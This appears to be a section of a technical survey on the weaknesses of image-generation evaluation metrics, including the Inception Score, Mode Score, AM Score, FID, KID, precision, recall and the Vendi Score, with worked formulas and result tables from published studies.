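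In *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D_r(x)) Alternative*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2017) found that the Inception Score was fairly consistent with the AM Score, a related measure they computed with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 itself. The Inception Score therefore seems good enough on CIFAR-10 to detect a generator that has lost whole categories, but small differences in score between good generators could come from the mix of categories.

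### Faces and bedrooms

A narrow subject causes a worse problem, because even a perfect generator should score low. Suppose Inception labels every real bedroom "four-poster" with probability 1. A perfect bedroom generator then scores 1. If another generator distorts a tenth of its bedrooms so badly that Inception labels them "window shade", also with probability 1, it scores 1.38.

In *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018) took 2,000 real images and replaced a growing share of them with a GAN's output. The score should have got worse, and it did for faces, but for bedrooms it improved. They used ResNet-34, a different ImageNet classifier, but report that Inception gives very similar results for the measures they tested. They attribute the failure to ImageNet's categories, and found that measures based on the network's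 internal features performed better.

The score can also fail on images of faces. *Learning to Avoid Errors in GANs by Manipulating Input Spaces* (2017) describes modules that shift a generator's random inputs towards inputs that produce better faces. The table gives scores for 50,000 images from each version, on a dataset of celebrity photographs.

| Faces | Appearance | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
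| Real photographs | – | 3.29 |
| Generator with three modules, given unshifted inputs | mostly severely broken | 2.58 |
| Generator without modules | many large flaws | 1.84 |
| Generator with three modules, used normally | far fewer large flaws | 1.83 |
| Three modules, with no limit on the shift | collapsed | 1.51 |

The real photographs score highest, but the broken faces come second. The paper's explanation is that Inception's last layer is robust to distortion. This could explain equal scores for flawed and improved faces, but not higher scores for broken ones. A more likely reason is that faces broken in different ways resemble different ImageNet classes, which makes Inception's predictions more varied.

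On CIFAR-10, the same kind of generator scored 4.59 with unshifted inputs and between 4.88 and 5.13 with shifted ones. The score therefore gave more sensible results on a dataset with ten different categories.

### Medical images

Medical researchers still use the score, though some acknowledge that it doesn't suit their images. In *orGAN*, Nataraj, Sogabe and Kawashima (2025) generated pictures of bleeding organs to train a program that locates bleeding during surgery. Their source images showed silicone organs built to bleed realistically. They compared two GANs after each of two training phases and got scores of 1.64, 2.22, 2.21 and 2.24. They chose the model that scored 2.24, citing its score and visual stability.

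The score doesn't support the choice, though it may have been a good one. The difference of 0.02 is less than 1% of the score, and repeated scores of the CIFAR-10 BigGAN varied by 1.4% with 5,000 images. The paper gives no score for the source images, so readers can't tell whether 2.24 is high or low for this subject. Nataraj and colleagues advise reading the scores only relative to one another, because Inception wasn't trained on surgical scenes. Even that comparison can mislead, since the worse generator can get the higher score on a narrow subject.

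Their test on footage of real surgery is much more informative. They trained the bleeding detector on three sets of images and tested it on 500 frames from each of two surgical videos.

| Training images | Correct frames, pig surgery | Correct frames, human heart surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Silicone organs only | 59% | 92% |
| Generated images only | 1% | 16% |
| Half of each | 86% | nearly 100% |

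The generated images were useful as a supplement and almost useless alone. An Inception Score of 2.24 could not have predicted either result.

*Benchmarking Vanilla GAN, DCGAN, and WGAN Architectures for MRI Reconstruction* (Mehwish, Shakir and colleagues, 2026) used the score for a task it suits even less, recovering a particular patient's scan from incomplete data. If a program gave every patient someone else's scan, the Inception Score wouldn't change. The right target is the score of the original scans, which the paper doesn't report.

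The paper reports scores of 2.9, 9.0 and 9.0 for its three GANs, but a later passage gives 6.5 for the first and 9.5 for the other two. A score of 9.0 is surprisingly high for greyscale scans of knees, hearts and brains, since real photographs of CIFAR-10's ten categories score only 11.24. Inception may assign different labels to different slices of the same organ, or the researchers may have computed the score in an unusual way. Scoring the original scans with the same code would help settle this.

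A set of $M$ distinct images can't score above $M$, so the scores of the two better GANs show that they hadn't collapsed to a handful of pictures. The scores don't measure whether the scans are accurate. The paper's other measures, which compare each reconstruction with its original, also rank the first GAN last. Mehwish and colleagues call the Inception Score exploratory, acknowledge that it wasn't designed for greyscale medical images, and recommend adding radiologists' ratings in future work.

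### Text-to-image models

Early text-to-image researchers often tested their models on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. These photographs usually show several objects, while a typical ImageNet photograph has one in the centre. *Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Hinz, Heinrich and Wermter, 2019) reports two problems that lower the score on COCO. For some real photographs, Inception spreads its probability over many labels, possibly because they contain several objects, and this raises $H(y|x)$. Inception also gives the same label to some quite different scenes, which lowers $H(y)$.

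Hinz and colleagues measured an Inception Score of 34.88 for real COCO photographs, while the published score for the SD-GAN model was 35.69. The gap is only 2%, and they didn't rerun SD-GAN, so different code could account for it. But even a tie would be a failure of the score, because no model at the time made images that people would mistake for photographs.

Hinz and colleagues proposed semantic object accuracy instead. They generate images from captions that mention an object, such as a pizza, then check whether an object detector finds one. The score is the share of images in which it does, averaged over 80 kinds of object. They also showed 200 people captions, each with one image from each of five models, and asked which image depicted the caption best. The table lists the models in order of how many of the 10,000 votes they received.

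| Images | Inception Score | Semantic object accuracy | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 34.88 | 75.0% | – |
| OP-GAN, the researchers' own model | 27.88 | 35.9% | 25.2% |
| DM-GAN | 32.32 | 33.4% | 22.4% |
| Obj-GAN | 24.09 | 27.1% | 21.0% |
| AttnGAN | 23.61 | 25.9% | 16.8% |
| AttnGAN with an object pathway | 24.76 | 25.5% | 14.7% |

Semantic object accuracy ranks the models exactly as the voters did and scores real photographs far higher. Hinz and colleagues conclude that the Inception Score was the worst predictor of the votes, but its rank correlation with them is 0.6, compared with 0.7 for FID once the sign is reversed, and five models are too few to separate the two. The case against the Inception Score is also weakened because voters were asked about the caption, which the score does not use.

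The detector used to measure semantic object accuracy relies heavily on texture. It can detect a zebra in a striped blob with no legs, so an accuracy of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of the objects look real.

### Correcting the classifier's confidence

A badly calibrated classifier caused part of the trouble in text-to-image work. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. In *TISE*, Dinh, Nguyen and Hua (2021) found that the version of Inception researchers used to score generated birds, which earlier researchers had retrained on bird photographs, was under-confident, meaning it was right more often than its probabilities implied.

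Their correction, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw outputs $z_k$ by a constant $T$ before applying softmax:

$$p(k|x) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A value of $T$ below 1 makes predictions more confident without changing their order. The researchers choose the $T$ that gives the highest likelihood to the correct labels of held-out photographs. For the bird classifier, this value was 0.598. With it, raw outputs of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck give probabilities of 0.82, 0.15 and 0.03 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

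To demonstrate the problem, Dinh and colleagues built a generator that makes unrealistic birds but gets a high Inception Score.

| Birds | Inception Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 24.16 | 46.27 |
| Deliberately bad generator | 5.12 | 13.05 |
| AttnGAN++, the researchers' own model | 4.78 | 15.13 |
| DM-GAN | 4.68 | 15.00 |
| StackGAN++ | 4.10 | 12.69 |

With the correction, the bad generator drops from first among the generators to below most of them, but it still beats StackGAN++, so the correction is useful but incomplete. One reason may be that the researchers fit $T$ to real photographs, and a classifier well calibrated on those may still be badly calibrated on malformed birds.

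The standard ImageNet version of Inception needed much less correction. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes, the best $T$ was 0.909, and only two adjacent GANs in the ranking of ten swapped places. The scores still rose a lot, from 12.43 to 18.80 for BigGAN. A small change in confidence can raise a score by half while barely changing the ranking, which is another reason not to compare scores from different classifiers.

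Generators outscore real photographs on COCO even after the calibration correction, so calibration doesn't explain the result. CPGAN scored 59.64 and AttnGAN++ 54.63, while real photographs scored 51.25. When 40 people rated images for naturalness and fit to the caption, CPGAN got 43.7 out of 100 and real photographs got 99.8. The corrected score ranked the five rated generators in the same order as people did, except that it swapped the top two, so it failed mainly at comparing generated images with real ones.

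Scenes with several objects are a better explanation. When Dinh and colleagues cropped out each detected object and scored the crops separately, real photographs then scored highest, at 8.63 against 6.38 for the best generator. This supports the explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of cropping, because they also switched to a classifier retrained on COCO's 80 object categories.

### What text-to-image researchers use instead

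Text-to-image researchers had begun to distrust the score by 2019, when *Object-driven Text-to-Image Synthesis via Adversarial Training* warned that it "can be saturated, even over-fitted" and that FID agrees better with human judgement. The 2023 survey *RenAIssance* lists several measures that take the text into account, alongside human ratings. One, the CLIP score, uses a network trained on images and captions to measure how well a picture matches its prompt. Another, R-precision, tests whether a generated image matches its own caption better than 99 random ones. For images made from written prompts, *Scale as a Modality* (November 2026) uses only benchmarks of how well they match the prompt, not the Inception Score or FID.

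The newer measures can also rank generated images above real ones if a model was trained with the same network that evaluates it. On the original R-precision, DM-GAN scored 91.9% and real photographs 68.6%, because such text-to-image models were trained with the network that computes the measure. When Dinh and colleagues replaced that network with CLIP, real photographs scored highest. Semantic object accuracy had the same problem with CPGAN, whose design included the object detector that the measure uses, and using a different detector for the evaluation fixed it.

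### Training the classifier on the same dataset

Barratt and Sharma propose a simple rule: use the original score only for ImageNet generators, and for any other dataset train a classifier on that dataset. On CIFAR-10, this makes $H(y|x)$ much more meaningful. With a classifier that Zhou and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, 99.6% of the real training images had an entropy below 0.05, and the large gap between trucks and birds disappeared. (The classifier had learned from these same images, so unseen photographs would probably do a little worse.)

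One drawback of this remedy is that scores become harder to compare, because every new classifier creates a new scale. Based on the entropies that Zhou and colleagues report, real CIFAR-10 training images should score at least 9.4 with their classifier if its predictions cover the ten categories evenly. Benny and colleagues got 8.45 for real images with another classifier for the same ten categories. Researchers would have to agree on one set of weights for each dataset and check the classifier's calibration, since the bird classifier shows that they can't assume it is good.

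The new classifier also lacks ImageNet's finer classes, which can reflect some of the variety within a category. Zhou and colleagues leave the best choice of classifier as an open problem.

Finally, the remedy needs labelled categories, and many datasets lack useful ones. A collection of bedrooms has only one category, and a classifier with a single output gives every generator a score of 1. For the MRI scans, a classifier of knees, hearts and brains would limit the score to 3, and blurred scans could still reach that maximum if the body parts were recognisable.

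## Scores that repair or replace it

Even with a classifier retrained on the right dataset, the Inception Score doesn't compare generated images with real ones. The smallest fix is to add the training data's class frequencies to the formula.

### Adding the training data's class frequencies

Che, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks*, proposed the Mode Score. If $r(y)$ is the class distribution of the training data, then

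$$\mathrm{MS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,r(y)\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y)\,\|\,r(y)\big)\Big)$$

The second divergence should penalise a generator whose class frequencies differ from those of the training data. In fact it has no such effect, because the Mode Score always equals the Inception Score:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\ln \mathrm{MS} &= \Big[-H(y|x) - \sum_k p(k)\ln r(k)\Big] - \Big[-H(y) - \sum_k p(k)\ln r(k)\Big] \\
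&= H(y) - H(y|x) = \ln \mathrm{IS}
\end{aligned}
$$

Both divergences have $r(y)$ as their second argument, so both contain the same sum over $\ln r(k)$, which cancels in the subtraction. Zhou and colleagues published this proof in 2017. In 2018, *An Improved Evaluation Framework for Generative Adversarial Networks* still described the Mode Score as better than the Inception Score at detecting missing classes.

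Che and colleagues' reason for the change was also mistaken. They worried that a generator collapsed to one bad image could get a perfect Inception Score, but identical images always score 1, the minimum.

Measuring the first divergence from the generated average $p(y)$ would stop the cancellation but only partly solve the problem. The logarithm of the score would then be $\ln \mathrm{IS} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(y)\,\|\,r(y))$, which still contains $H(y)$ and so rewards an even spread across classes. If 90% of the training images are cats and the rest are split evenly between dogs and trucks, the highest-scoring generator would produce only 68% cats.

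The AM Score, which Zhou and colleagues proposed with their AM-GAN, drops $H(y)$ altogether:

$$\mathrm{AM} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(r(y)\,\|\,p(y)\big) + \mathbb{E}_x H\big(p(y|x)\big)$$

A lower AM Score is better, and the minimum is 0. Here $r(y)$ is the average prediction for the training images from a classifier trained on the same dataset. If its predictions are perfectly confident, a generator that reproduces the dataset's 90% share of cats gets an AM Score of 0, while one that draws all three classes equally often gets 0.70. The second generator has the higher Inception Score, 3 against 1.48.

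Putting $r(y)$ first penalizes a missing class heavily. Suppose the training data has three equally common classes and the generator never produces one of them. If the classifier still gives that class an average probability of 0.001, the divergence is 1.67, compared with about 0.4 with the arguments reversed. The penalty depends on very small probabilities, though, and lowering that average to 0.0001 raises the divergence to 2.43.

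(An earlier version of the AM Score, in the 2017 paper with the cancellation proof, kept the form of the Mode Score and reversed both divergences. That version has no upper limit, because it grows as the classifier's probabilities for the wrong classes approach zero.)

During training on CIFAR-10, the AM Score and both of its terms fell steadily, as they should, whereas $H(y)$ under the ImageNet classifier had moved in the wrong direction. But CIFAR-10's classes are equally common, so this was a weak test of the new term. Entropy made up 0.124 of LabelGAN's AM Score of 0.13 and 0.079 of AM-GAN's 0.08. The ranking of these GANs therefore depended almost entirely on how confidently the classifier labelled their images.

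The AM Score (lower is better) doesn't detect within-class collapse. The collapsed AC-GAN\* scored 0.17, much better than the plain GAN's 0.45. Cutting the class reward to a tenth reduced the collapse but worsened the score to 0.23. Training the class-predicting part of the discriminator on generated images too also reduced the collapse, but improved the score to 0.10. Zhou and colleagues suspect that slight collapse can improve the score because the remaining images are easier to classify. When they fixed AM-GAN's labels in advance, its AM Score improved from 0.08 to 0.05 while its Inception Score fell from 8.83 to 8.35. They saw signs of reduced variety in that version, but they call the evidence "not very strict", and images within classes were equally similar in both versions.

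### Fréchet Inception Distance

FID compares images by their features instead of their predicted classes. The features are the 2,048 numbers in Inception's last pooling layer, from which the network computes its class outputs. Heusel and colleagues calculated it as follows:

1. Run all the training images through Inception and keep the 2,048 features of each.
2. Compute the mean of each feature and the covariance of every pair of features, which describes how they vary together.
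3. Do the same for 50,000 generated images.
4. Compute the distance between a Gaussian distribution with the first mean and covariance and one with the second.

If the real images have mean $m_r$ and covariance matrix $C_r$, and the generated images have $m_g$ and $C_g$, then

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_r - m_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_r + C_g - 2(C_r C_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this is just $(m_r - m_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$, so FID rises if the generated images have the wrong average or the wrong amount of variation.

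Within-class collapse reduces the variation in image features, which raises FID. Suppose the class averages of one feature have a variance of 1, and the variance within each class is also 1. The standard deviation over all real images is then $\sqrt{2}$. If a generator repeats the most typical picture of each class, the standard deviation falls to 1 and the feature adds $(\sqrt{2} - 1)^2 \approx 0.17$ to FID, while the Inception Score could stay the same.

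FID is less sensitive if the generator repeats an arbitrary picture of each class, because the spread of each feature stays about the same. The collapse still changes the covariance matrix, since a thousand different pictures can vary in at most 999 directions, while the feature space has 2,048. But the penalty can be small. In the memorisation experiment by Gulrajani and colleagues, 1,024 stored photographs were enough to beat a GAN on FID.

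FID's advantage over the Inception Score on damaged faces may be smaller than Heusel and colleagues' experiment suggests. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) reports tests in which the Inception Score responded to damage more consistently than it did in that experiment.

Evidence is mixed on whether FID detects missing classes. *Improving the Evaluation of Generative Models with Fuzzy Logic* (2020) used half of a dataset's classes as the reference, then replaced them one at a time with classes from the other half. FID rose almost linearly on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and on the 100-class CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it stopped rising after three of the five classes had been replaced.

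### What is wrong with FID

FID still depends on how Inception represents images. *RA-ClipScore* (Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2026) says many researchers now replace Inception because it misses features unrelated to ImageNet. FID can also improve while images get worse, as the visible pattern in *AdvFD* showed. A model that copies the training set also gets an excellent FID.

*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* describes memorization-informed FID, which is meant to penalize generators that copy training images. This measure finds the distance from each generated image to the most similar training image and averages these distances. If the average falls below a threshold, the measure divides FID by that average, which makes the score much worse. The organisers of a competition to generate dog pictures used it. Because the measure relies on an average, a generator could offset some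 copies with other images that are far from every training image.

Because FID treats the features as Gaussian, it is zero whenever the means and covariances match, whatever the shapes of the two distributions. For example, if a real feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, a generator that produces only the values −1 and 1, equally often, has an FID of zero on that feature. Class-aware FID reduces this problem by computing the distance separately for each class and averaging the results. But 50,000 images of 1,000 classes leave only 50 per class, far too few to estimate the covariances of 2,048 features well.

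Even the whole set of 50,000 images is small for estimating FID. The covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and errors in them raise FID on average. *Demystifying MMD GANs* proves that no formula can give an unbiased estimate of FID from a finite sample. It also constructs two Gaussian distributions that FID consistently ranks in the wrong order with 50,000 samples.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, published in October, work out how large the error can be. They assume that the features are exactly Gaussian and that the real distribution is known. With $d$ features and $n$ generated images, the standard estimate can be too high by an amount proportional to $d^2/n$, while its random error is only about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The number of images therefore has to grow with the square of the number of features, which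 for Inception is about 4.2 million. (These are worst-case rates without their constants, so they don't mean that a real evaluation needs 4.2 million images.)

Most of the $1/n$ error is easy to cancel. In the simplest version of extrapolation to an infinite sample, the researcher computes FID from one third of the $N$ images and again from the other two thirds, then combines them:

$$\mathrm{FID}_\infty = 2\,\mathrm{FID}_{2N/3} - \mathrm{FID}_{N/3}$$

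If the error is $a/n$, the first term contributes $2 \times 3a/(2N)$ and the second subtracts $3a/N$, so they cancel. The remaining error is up to about $d^3/n^2$. Chen and colleagues extend the method to cancel further terms. They also add a more elaborate estimator whose error is about $\sqrt{d/n}$, and prove that no estimator can achieve a better rate.

They then tested the estimators on seven ImageNet generators, using reference values computed from 300,000 images. With Inception features and 50,000 images, the elaborate estimator had the lowest average error. One of the extended extrapolations needed only 10,000 images to match the accuracy of ordinary extrapolation with 50,000. In some cases the uncorrected FID was noticeably too high even with 300,000 images. These corrections bring FID closer to the value its formula would give with unlimited images, but it still depends on Inception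 features and assumes they are Gaussian.

### Other comparisons with real images

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which *Demystifying MMD GANs* introduced, avoids both the Gaussian fit and the bias. It computes a similarity between pairs of images from their feature vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$k(u,v) = \Big(\frac{u^\top v}{d} + 1\Big)^3$$

KID is the average similarity between two real images, plus the average between two generated images, minus twice the average between a real and a generated one. It is zero if the two sets have the same distribution. Leaving out comparisons of an image with itself makes the estimate unbiased. In a comparison using 2,000 images, KID was already close to zero while FID was still quite large.

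KID still uses Inception's features, and its cubic kernel compares distributions only up to their third moments, which describe lopsidedness. *M3-Score* (2026), a measure for generated radiology images, uses a distance similar to KID's for realism and reports memorisation and coverage separately.

Precision and recall also separate realism from variety. With balls $B$ that reach from each image to one of its nearest neighbours in the same set, recall and a later alternative called coverage are

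$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\Big[r_i \in \bigcup_j B(g_j)\Big], \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\Big[\text{some } g_j \in B(r_i)\Big]$$

where $r_i$ is a real image, $g_j$ a generated one, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If a generator makes many exact copies of one picture per class, every ball around a generated image shrinks to a point and recall drops to almost zero. Coverage draws its balls around real images, so one malformed generated image can't inflate it.

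Recall can fail badly at detecting missing classes. In the class-replacement test, it did not detect the loss of variety on Fashion-MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it rose when no reference classes were left. Neither recall nor precision detects memorisation, because exact copies of the reference images score a perfect 1 on both.

Salvy and colleagues designed versions that limit how much any single image can contribute, and calibrated them so that a score of 0.4 means the set is equivalent to one with 40% good images and 60% bad ones. When they gradually replaced CIFAR-10 images with noise, theirs was the only coverage measure that fell in proportion to the share replaced. The best CIFAR-10 generators scored only about 0.4, which is surprisingly low for images that people often mistake for real ones. Salvy and colleagues note that top scores seem to rise with the size of the training set.

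They computed these measures from the features of DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images, as Stein and colleagues had recommended. These features can also replace Inception's in the FID formula. The table shows some of Stein and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10, all with DINOv2 features. A higher human error rate means people found the images harder to tell from real ones.

| Generator | Human error | Fréchet distance | Precision | Recall |
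|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESFLOW | 9% | 1,301 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| NVAE | 13% | 921 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| ACGAN | 15% | 1,208 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| LOGAN | 21% | 882 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| BigGAN | 39% | 327 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| StyleGAN2-ada | 39% | 306 | 0.71 | 0.51 |

The Fréchet distance follows human judgement closely, with NVAE the one clear exception. Precision is highest for the generator that fooled people least, so better features don't fix every score.

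CIFAR-10 is an easy test, though, and the diffusion models that FID underrated provide better evidence for newer features. Using DINOv2 features, Salvy and colleagues found that diffusion models scored better than GANs on all four datasets they tested. They also changed the formula, so the improvement may not come from DINOv2 alone. The 2026 experiment with pMF-B is a cleaner comparison, because the version trained on SigLIP 2's features looked better despite its much worse FID.

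*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* also cites work that ranked generators more sensibly on datasets other than ImageNet by using features learned without labels. Salvy and colleagues consider it an open question which network is best.

A single distance doesn't show what went wrong, so Lu and colleagues use CLIP to rate every image for a list of attributes such as "beard". They then use the KL divergence to compare the distribution of each attribute's ratings in the generated and training images. Comparing pairs of attributes can reveal implausible combinations, such as babies with beards.

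### Measuring variety without labels

The Vendi Score needs neither classes nor real images. The user chooses a measure of similarity that gives 1 for identical images, often the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors. For $n$ images, the program puts all the similarities into an $n \times n$ matrix, divides it by $n$ and computes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. These are non-negative and add up to 1, so they have an entropy:

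$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score is 1 if all $n$ images are identical and $n$ if they have nothing in common. Two images with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of 1.75. *The Vendi Score* interprets the result as the effective number of unique images.

The Vendi Score equals the Inception Score when the classifier is certain about every image and similarity is 1 for two images of the same class and 0 otherwise. The non-zero eigenvalues are then the shares of the classes, so both scores equal $e^{H(y)}$. Using a graded similarity fixes two faults of the Inception Score, because similar classes no longer count as completely different and differences within a class can raise the score.

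The Vendi Score can't exceed the number of distinct images or, with cosine similarity, the number of features. It doesn't measure realism, so badly distorted images can score high if they differ enough from one another.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises it to a family of scores by replacing the entropy with one of order $q$:

$$\mathrm{VS}_q = \Big(\sum_i \lambda_i^q\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

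As $q$ approaches 1, this becomes the original score. Small values of $q$ give more weight to rare kinds of image, while an infinite $q$ gives $1/\lambda_{\max}$, the version most sensitive to duplicates. The paper recommends reporting a small-$q$ score and the infinite-$q$ score alongside a measure of quality. It also found that the infinite-$q$ score correlates strongly with a measure of memorisation. The connection must be indirect, because the formula doesn't use the training images. A set of different photographs scores the same whether the generator invented or copied them.

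In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) tested the Vendi Score against human judgements of diversity. They first had to make those judgements reliable. They showed people two sets of eight images and asked which was more diverse. In a pilot with known answers, people were right 26.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. Naming the attribute to judge, such as the colour of apples, raised this to 53.3%. Asking people to count the different colours before answering raised it to 77.9%.

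The main study collected 24,591 judgements, including pilots, on five text-to-image models and 86 combinations of an object and an attribute. The researchers computed the Vendi Score with features from several networks, including Inception, DINOv2 and CLIP, and checked how often it matched people's choice of set. They left out ties, so guessing would be right half the time.

The score agreed with people in about 65% of comparisons, with no significant difference between networks. When people's counts for the two sets differed by more than four, agreement rose to about 80%, and networks that used only the image, including Inception, did best. But Inception did poorly on the pilot images. Albuquerque and colleagues suggest that its features are good for detecting nearly identical pictures but can give misleading results when something else varies, such as the background behind the same animal.

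Inception's features therefore contain useful information about variety within a class, which the Inception Score loses when it reduces each image to class probabilities.

### Which score detects which fault

The table compares the main scores fault by fault. A dash means that neither the formula nor a test described here determines the entry. The Mode Score has the same entries as the Inception Score.

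| Fault | Inception Score | AM Score | FID | Recall | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing classes | usually detects | detects a change in class frequencies | detects, but stalled on CIFAR-10 | failed on two datasets | – |
| Within-class collapse | misses | misses | detects, sometimes weakly | detects exact repeats | detects clear cases |
| Memorisation | misses | misses | misses | misses | misses |
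| Adversarial images | fooled | can be fooled | fooled | – | – |
| Unfamiliar domains | failed on bedrooms and faces | worked on CIFAR-10; needs labels | mixed results on faces | – | – |
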